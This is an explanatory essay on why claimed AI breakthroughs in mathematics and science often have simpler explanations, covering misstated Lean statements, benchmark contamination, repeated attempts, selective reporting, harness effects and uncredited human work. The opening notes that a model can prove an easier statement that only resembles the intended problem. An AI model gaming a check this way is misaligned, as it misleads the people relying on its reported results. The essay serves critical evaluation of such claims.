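A model can also prove an easier statement that resembles the famous problem. Lean doesn't detect this, because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it was given.

On 30 November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system, Aristotle, had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for about thirty years. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), Aristotle took six hours, and a proof checker accepted the result. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev posted that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

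The problem starts with a few whole numbers that are at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding powers of these numbers, using each power at most once. Erdős assumed that the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each starting number *d*, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

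In the version that Aristotle solved, the list includes 1, since any number to the power zero is 1. The list for 3, 4 and 7 is then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By an old result called Brown's criterion, such a list produces every whole number if it starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. Erdős's condition guarantees this because the powers of *d* below any entry *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). All the smaller entries together therefore add up to at least *x* − 1, which completes the proof. In the harder version the list leaves out 1 and perhaps other small powers, so it starts with 3 or more and Brown's criterion doesn't apply.

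Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation of how this happened. Erdős discussed the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made that version of the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed until the mathematician Boris Alexeev tried Aristotle on it. Bloom found the result impressive but considered it about as difficult as a mathematics competition problem.

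The obvious check is to have an expert read the formal statement. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a Lean forum discussion, Kevin Buzzard asked for this within an hour, before "everyone goes crazy". Experts can also test the statement by trying to prove easy special cases, as in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a library of open problems written in Lean. If an easy case is false, or the full problem is trivial, the translation is probably wrong.

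Software can stop a model from changing the question, but only if people have written the question correctly. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a program called Comparator that keeps its own copy of the statement and rejects any proof of a different one. It also rejects a proof that redefines a term in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. But if Comparator's copy contains Erdős's omission, it will accept a proof of the easier problem.

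Even a careful translation into formal language can leave room for argument. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For another, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density".

### Having seen the test

Contamination makes a test easier because the model's training data included the questions or their answers. Tao has pointed out that this is a matter of degree. It ranges from reproducing a memorised solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do all the time.

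A developer may also have had access to the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of difficult unpublished problems compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

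When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The version OpenAI tested in December was a different model and had more computing time, so the April result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But OpenAI's own score was hard to interpret while outsiders had to take the company's word about how it had used them. Evaluators can check for such training by keeping some problems hidden from the developer and comparing the model's scores on the hidden and visible ones.

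Another check is to use questions newer than the model's training data. For *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of its release. The models had done well in contests that ask only for a final number, but this one required full proofs. Expert graders gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 25% of the available points and every other model less than 5%. Familiarity with old contest questions may have inflated the earlier scores, but a model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning, which a proof would expose.

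These low scores were soon out of date. In July 2025 the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that solved five of the six International Olympiad problems each scored 35 points out of 42, or 83%. Those problems were new too, so the models hadn't memorised the answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and that the Olympiad itself certified Google DeepMind's result.

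An open problem has no published answer to memorise, but the model may have learned from unpublished work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had constructed the first known non-sofic group, settling a long-standing question in group theory. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. He was surprised that OpenAI's model took the same route as he had, because most researchers favoured another.

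Thom asked OpenAI whether his chats had entered its training data and whether the model could read them while it worked. Sellke, who works for OpenAI, replied that this had not happened. Thom now thinks the reply addressed only the second possibility. On 29 June he had switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats, but that didn't cover earlier ones. He doesn't claim to have proof, and two people who know a subject well may choose the same route independently. Checking dates doesn't help here, because private chats have no publication date and outsiders can't search the training data.

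### Many attempts and a checker

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved one FrontierMath problem in 1 of 11 attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts include at least one success is

$$1-\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{50}\approx 0.99$$

The chance that one attempt fails is 10/11, so the chance that all 50 fail is 10/11 raised to the 50th power. A model that usually fails can therefore look as if it almost always succeeds.

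If an AI gets a problem right about 1 time in 11, 50 attempts would produce about 45 wrong answers and four or five right ones, and someone who picks an answer at random still has only a 1 in 11 chance of getting a right one. Choosing the most common answer works if the wrong answers are all different, but fails if the same wrong answer appears in 10 attempts. This method is even less useful for proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have little in common and a common argument can be wrong.

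With Lean, the model can submit all 50 and keep whichever one compiles. This advantage shrinks quickly when the checker is less reliable. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. From 50 attempts, they would accept about 4.5 correct proofs and 2.3 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Feng and colleagues had much worse results, with experts rejecting 137 of the 200 answers that had passed the software's screening.

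More attempts don't help with every problem, and the success rate over 11 attempts at one problem is little guide to the rate on any other. Adamczewski and Bloom had GPT-6 Astra make 172 attempts at 56 open Erdős problems, two to five for each, and it solved none of them. At a success rate of 1 in 11, about 16 attempts would have succeeded. Astra solved another two problems in one of three attempts at each, so a single attempt at either would probably have failed. In two of four attempts, it also disproved the conjecture in problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem".

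Anyone judging such a result should ask how many attempts the developer made and what they cost, and run the model again if possible. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. Luck is a poor explanation for these results, especially as Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions to each problem include three distinct arguments.

### Reporting only the successes

A company can also try many problems and announce only the ones it solves. A model that solves 3% of hard problems would solve about 21 out of 700. If the company publishes those 21 and doesn't mention the rest, outsiders can't distinguish the model from one that tried 21 problems and solved them all.

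In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said of the evidence for AI's mathematical ability that "successes are announced and failures are not". After OpenAI published its ten results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

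The choice of problems matters as much as the number. Tao has said that the Erdős collection has a long tail of problems that hardly anyone has worked on, some of which are easy. An AI can try all of them in a few days, which no mathematician would bother to do. After problem 124 was solved, Tao noted that people were already searching the rest of Bloom's site for misstated problems and others that could be solved quickly. Bloom agrees that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure until his website made them better known, and that they needed only small changes to standard techniques. He makes an exception for a few, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers.

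Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to address both difficulties. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones whose solutions would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, and it had to write its proof in Lean.

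GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Astra's budget was accidentally too large, because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices and the software charged for it at about half the true rate. Its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true price, which excluded a $405 disproof of the conjecture in problem 1.

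The list of problems was complete before the test began, so we can count the failures as well as the successes. The first 68 attempts cost $300 each and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to five solutions and the cost to over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The result would have seemed much more impressive if the researchers had announced five solved Erdős problems without mentioning the cost or the other 63 problems.

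The problems soon proved more solvable than the first scores suggested. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release. This count isn't a benchmark score, because it includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, with or without AI. But Bloom had picked the problems for their difficulty before anyone solved them, so nobody can say they were easy problems that had been overlooked. He estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

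### The five checks on Navier–Stokes and Riemann

Here is how the five explanations fare against the two most famous results:

| Simpler explanation | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in print | Fails, though the strategy was public | Fails for the whole proof; too early to judge its parts |
| The question was easier | Fails, though the result needs an outside force | Fails |
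| The model had seen the answer | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Many attempts and a checker | Applies | Probably applies, to an unknown extent |
| Selective reporting or an easy target | Applies in part | Applies in part |

The AI could have retrieved a solution only if one had been published and every specialist had missed it. That is believable for an obscure Erdős problem, but hardly believable for two problems with million-dollar prizes. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could find the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but the published version of that method still had a force that was too rough. The Riemann proof builds on Stepanov's published argument. People will have to work through the proof to learn how many of its other steps were already in the literature.

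The Riemann proof is less likely than the Navier–Stokes proof to answer a changed question, because other people had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. According to Head Topics, Andrew Sutherland also checked whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That check should have failed if the Lean version had meant something weaker. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI proved two of the four statements that the official description allows. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* remarked that the published work was narrower than the announcement had suggested, but the official question did not change.

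Making many attempts clearly helped with Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked independently and Lean had checked their answers, each would have needed only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of success to give the group a 50% chance. The agents in fact shared ideas, so this isn't an estimate of their ability, but it shows how little one can infer about a single agent from the group's success. There is no comparable figure for Riemann. Claude worked with Alpöge for about six weeks, and Alpöge has described several approaches they tried, but not how many attempts failed or what the computing cost.

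OpenAI was fairly open about which famous problems it had attempted in September. Its agents tried all six open Millennium problems and solved one, Navier–Stokes, so the success is less surprising than if they had tried only that problem. The agents failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude had in August. Alpöge and Claude proved it on the third known serious attempt by an AI company's model, though the three attempts used different models and different amounts of human help.

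Both problems may have had less direct attention than their fame suggests. Scientific American described the use of an outside force as an "often-ignored" part of the Navier–Stokes problem. In August, its article *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* said that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis because they considered it a waste of time. So part of the difficulty may have been that few people thought it sensible to try. This explanation is weaker here than for a forgotten Erdős problem, because specialists have studied both problems for generations and proved many partial results.

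Contamination is the hardest of the five to judge. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI's model began training on 28 August and was still training when the agents began. Buckmaster and Alpöge had made their breakthrough on 15 August, and Buckmaster says they had been putting all their drafts into Codex. The model could therefore have learned from their work, although the dates don't make that likely. OpenAI points out, however, that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result is a different theorem, with no outside force.

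Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times, so outsiders can't inspect its training data either. Understanding AI reports that Masullo's draft had been circulating among mathematicians for months. There is no public sign that Claude had seen it, and since readers have found problems in the draft, copying it alone would not have produced a proof that Lean accepts. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI could search its training data for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts and let an independent auditor confirm what it found.

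## Simpler explanations for AI breakthroughs outside mathematics

AI breakthroughs in other fields have also turned out smaller than they first looked. Five explanations cover the best-known cases: error, a misleading comparison group, leaked answers, uncredited human work, and help from the surrounding software. These overlap with the explanations for mathematical results, but hardly any other field has an equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, so errors can go undetected for much longer.

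### Errors that looked like insight

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a six-game match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He won the first game but was puzzled by Deep Blue's 44th move, which it made when it was already losing. Andy Boyd, in a talk for the University of Houston, repeats the writer Nate Silver's account that Kasparov decided such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". In this interpretation, the computer had calculated so far ahead that the move had a purpose no human could see.

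Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later gave Silver a much more mundane explanation. As he described it on UALR Public Radio (2014), Deep Blue was calculating the move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but a bug made it switch to a completely different move at the last second.

According to The Conversation, the engineers fixed the bug before the second game, and Deep Blue won two of the next five games and drew the other three. The bug could therefore have helped Deep Blue win the match only by unsettling Kasparov, and Boyd thinks nobody will ever fully know how much effect it had. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* expresses caution about Silver's version and refers readers to a grandmaster's 1997 analysis so they can judge for themselves.

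People don't always check a debunking more carefully than the original claim, and the story of the bug contains a mistake. In a 2012 article for Wired, Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising the move as an incredibly refined way of "defending while ahead". But Deep Blue was behind in the first game, so Seirawan was almost certainly talking about a different move.

In materials science, Google DeepMind announced in November 2023 that its system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, which it compared to 800 years' worth of knowledge. GNoME's neural network predicts which arrangements of atoms will be stable. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then works out the energy of the promising ones, and the results help train the next version of the network. A crystal is stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds, so finding a new crystal can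 show that others are unstable. By DeepMind's count, 381,000 of the new crystals were still stable once the others were taken into account.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Silicon Republic reports that they went through the first 250 entries in the database and found many that relied on an unlikely ordering of metal atoms. Similar metals tend to occupy the available sites in a crystal at random, so software that arranges them in a regular alternating pattern may list a known disordered compound as a new one. Other entries were credible but, in the critics' words, "trivial adaptations of known materials".

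The first 250 entries aren't a random sample and make up less than 0.1% of the 381,000, so the critique can't show what share of the whole list is wrong. According to a news article reposted in a forum thread, *OT: AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures*, some critics were calling for a retraction two years after publication because many of the crystals were duplicates.

GNoME was still a useful method for proposing compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri, quoted by 404 Media, were confident that "the underlying approach is sound". DeepMind reported that experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which supports the accuracy of the predictions but also means that people were reaching some of the same compounds without GNoME. The main problem was the word "discovered". Helix (2026) distinguishes identifying a crystal from discovering it, which requires experimental verification.

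### A misleading comparison group

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass to practise. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito reported a similar result. They gave GPT-4 a score of 297, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Arizona, the strictest state, required 273.

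A percentile depends on who else took the test. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile came from people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates take the exam in July, and many of those who come in February are there because they failed in July. They score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated how the same performance would rank in other groups:

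| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July candidates | just under 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

None of these figures is the true percentile. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says first-time candidates are the fairest comparison, unless the point is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers, in which case it should be the people who passed. Katz and Bommarito reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

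Changing the comparison group doesn't change the score, so GPT-4 still passed comfortably. Separately, Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays. GPT-4 also compared worst with people on the essays, which are the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers use to compare models. Each task comes from an open-source project in which someone reported a fault and a programmer fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see. For about two years, companies presented rising scores on it as evidence that their models were getting better at programming.

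But the programmers' fixes are public, and models train on public code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The company said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* also reports a fault that lowers scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 82 of them (59.4%). For example, a test might require a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

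These 82 tasks are about a sixth of the benchmark. A model that had seen none of the answers might fail every one of them even if it were good at programming, while a model that remembered the original fixes could pass. Models certainly got better at programming in those years, but nobody can work out from these scores by how much.

An answer can also leak to an AI system through the documents people give it. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose scientific hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank them. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it about a problem they had already solved but not yet published. News outlets reported that it had matched their ten years of work in two days, as in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

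The problem concerned small pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can make the bacteria more dangerous. The pieces travel in a protein shell, like a virus, but need a tail to get into a new cell. Penadés's team wanted to know how the same piece of DNA had got into so many different species. They concluded that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that each tail suits a different kind of bacterium. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first, and Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

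Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) includes a reader's quotation from New Scientist, which reported that the co-scientist had been given the team's 2023 paper on how certain pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. At that time, the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later learned that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The AI may have reached the right answer simply because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist.

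The co-scientist did put those pieces together, and most people would see some value in that. Penadés told the BBC that it also offered four other sensible hypotheses, including one his team hadn't thought of and had begun to work on. Comparing the team's ten years with the AI's two days is much harder to defend. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the scientists say that much of their time goes into choosing the right question and running experiments that lead nowhere. The AI received a well-chosen question and did no experiments. Nobody would have known that its top-ranked hypothesis was right if the team hadn't spent years testing it.

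### Uncredited human work

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic reported a discovery in biology. Its agents searched a huge collection of DNA for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

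One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a second gene, of unknown purpose, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long. The layout looks a little like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the finding was preliminary but might be a new mechanism for gene editing.

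A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his group had worked on the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations.

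In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says his material may have reached the model through training, though he doesn't claim to know that the company took his work. He thinks it more plausible that people contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. The lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

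Part of the discovery had also been published before. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 study in the Journal of Virology had described the enzyme in one of these viruses and the non-coding stretch of DNA next to it. Claude went further by noticing that this stretch consists of repeats, connecting it with the neighbouring gene and suggesting that the three parts belong together.

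The best evidence for Anthropic's account is in the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the agents' transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. If they are right, Claude could have spotted the pattern without having seen this family of enzymes before. But the transcripts can't show whether something in training made the agent more inclined to look there or to find the pattern interesting. Anthropic could search its training data for Mestre's drafts, as OpenAI could search its own for Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

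The pattern is promising, but nobody yet knows its function. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that the repeats produce separate pieces of RNA. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called the agents' freedom to decide what was interesting "a real shift", but said most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

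### Help from the surrounding software

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize designed the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is what its co-founder Chollet means by intelligence.

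When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI claimed that the model had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. A much lower score appeared the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning:

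| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cites the result at the bottom right of this table. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. The best score with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

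A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW, which had also printed the comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation could triple Sol's score. The makers of Strands Agents, another harness, say it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, a near-perfect score doesn't require Astra.

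In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% was about eight times Sol's score and twice that of Opus 5, so the software doesn't explain the improvement between models. Astra also learned quickly, and with the adapter it finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the typical person who completed them. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. It now calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

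Software can also make a model look less able than it is. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could solve an old problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, but couldn't get past the first level of some of these games. The harness was deleting Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol couldn't build on its earlier thinking. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also made models look less able by rejecting correct programs. It therefore makes sense to look for simpler explanations of AI's failures as well as its successes.

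### Results that withstood the checks

AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures is a good example of a breakthrough that has not been explained away. Every two years, researchers who predict protein structures enter a contest called CASP. The organisers give them only the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to the accuracy of an experiment. It scored 87 on the hardest class of proteins, for which the best score two years earlier had been below 60.

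The contest's design ruled out most of the simpler explanations. The program couldn't have seen the protein structures because nobody had published them, and DeepMind couldn't report only its successes because the organisers chose the proteins. About a hundred other groups attempted the same proteins, so the program's results could be compared fairly with theirs. Checking the predictions against the experimental structures revealed any errors.

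AlphaFold depended on a great deal of human work, since it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. DeepMind never hid this, and the other groups had the same data. AlphaFold also predicts only a protein's final shape and doesn't explain how the protein folds. But biologists now use its predictions routinely, and its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

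DeepMind's AlphaGo faced a similarly public test in March 2016, when it played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won four. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so odd that some professional commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. Unlike Deep Blue's strange move, which came from a bug, AlphaGo's turned out to be useful later in the game, and professionals went on to study it.

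In 2017 DeepMind tested whether AlphaGo was mainly recombining the human games it had trained on. The company trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported a surprising weakness in KataGo, a leading Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, largely by luring it into misjudging stones arranged in a circle. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo himself. These results gave people reason to doubt that such programs understand Go as people do, but no one has explained away AlphaGo's wins against Lee, who had no such trick.

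### Why nobody knows how often it happens

How much suspicion a new AI breakthrough deserves depends on what share of them turn out to have a simpler explanation. A share of 80% would justify a lot of suspicion, and 5% very little. The cases above are well known partly because simpler explanations were found for them, so they can't be used to estimate this share. Adding AlphaFold and AlphaGo doesn't make them a fair sample.

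Selective memory also distorts how often AI breakthroughs seem to fail. Suppose 20 of 100 celebrated results later fail, and people remember three-quarters of those as failures but only one in eight of the other 80 as breakthroughs. They will then remember 15 failures and 10 successes, so 60% of breakthroughs will seem to fail when only 20% do. Something like this probably happens, because news outlets report retractions but not that a result still works. Hardly anyone still calls it a breakthrough when a phone transcribes speech or plays chess better than any grandmaster.

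But a result can also look solid because nobody has been able to check it. Martínez could re-examine the bar exam claim because exam statistics were available, whereas no outsider can search the training data behind the enzyme discovery. Some successes now counted as genuine may have simpler explanations that only the company could find.

The best-known survey of such failures is *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by Kapoor and Narayanan, who also wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Leakage means a model gets information in a test that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a program that predicts who has high blood pressure will look excellent if its data include who takes blood-pressure drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

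Kapoor and Narayanan also examined the prediction of civil wars, where complex machine-learning models seemed to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one study, the researchers had filled gaps in their data before separating the training cases from the test cases, so the filled-in values carried information from one set to the other. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected errors of this kind, the complex models had no meaningful advantage over logistic regression.

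Their survey shows that leakage is widespread, but not how common it is. They collected 294 papers in which someone had already found leakage, and nobody knows how many papers without leakage they would have had to read to find that many. Most of the models were small and built by scientists for a single purpose, so the survey provides little evidence about language models.

A few reviews have come closer to measuring how often such claims are flawed, because they chose the papers before looking for faults. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts and colleagues, 2021) searched for every study that used machine learning to find or assess COVID-19 in chest scans, examined 62 in detail, and judged none of the models fit for use in a clinic. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (McGreivy and Hakim,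 2024) reviewed research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and similar systems. Of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had beaten a standard method, 60 had the same problem as the bar exam comparison, because they used a weak version of the standard method.

Those figures are alarming, but they come from ordinary research papers in two fields, one of them during an emergency. A celebrated result gets far more scrutiny than a typical paper, so a serious fault is more likely to be found. But results are celebrated because they look extraordinary, and mistakes often produce results that look extraordinary. The rate for famous breakthroughs could therefore be higher or lower than in these reviews.

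To measure how often AI breakthroughs are explained away, someone would have to define a breakthrough, for example as any AI result that several major newspapers reported in a given year, and then follow all of them for some years. They would also need a rule for what counts as explaining one away. Deep Blue could be counted as a failure because its mysterious move was a bug, or as a success because it won the match. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but not in the top tenth of ordinary candidates, and Claude noticed something in the DNA of those viruses even if Mestre noticed it first. Depending on how strict the rule is, the same few cases could give a rate near zero or near 100%.

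Even a good overall rate would be a poor guide to the Riemann proof, because it would include many results that failed because of plain errors or poor comparisons. A proof that Lean has checked is very unlikely to fail in either way.

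## Whether a simple explanation makes an achievement smaller

An explanation can show that an achievement didn't happen as described, or it can describe how a real achievement came about. The ten supposedly open Erdős problems that GPT-5 was said to have solved in October 2025 already had published solutions, so they were not evidence that it could do original mathematics. Deep Blue, however, did beat Kasparov, and it still counts as a win now that we know the machine did it by examining enormous numbers of positions.

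A description of the method may still undermine what people concluded from the result. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Perhaps the company had tried all the open Erdős problems until it solved one, or this problem was unusually easy, or someone had found a better way to prompt the model. AI would still have solved the problem, but the solution would no longer support the idea that models are getting smarter at a steady rate and will soon surpass people. To support that idea, OpenAI needed to show that earlier models couldn't solve the problem. A mathematician soon reproduced the result with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale.

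By then everyone knew that the conjecture was false, which was a big hint because most mathematicians had believed it. If the older model could have found the disproof unaided, the new model's success is weaker evidence of a sudden improvement, and the older model was more capable than its users had realised.

### The AI effect and Hofstadter's chess program

In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck observed that throughout the history of AI research, once a program could do something, people stopped regarding that ability as evidence of intelligence. This pattern, called the "AI effect", is especially strong once people understand how the program works.

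Kasparov's first game against Deep Blue, in February 1996, shows why a simple explanation can make an achievement seem smaller. The computer gave up a pawn, which Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move" in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He could see no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back, and he thought a computer would never play like that. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn. This explanation didn't make the move any worse, but the move was no longer a sign that the machine judged positions as he did.

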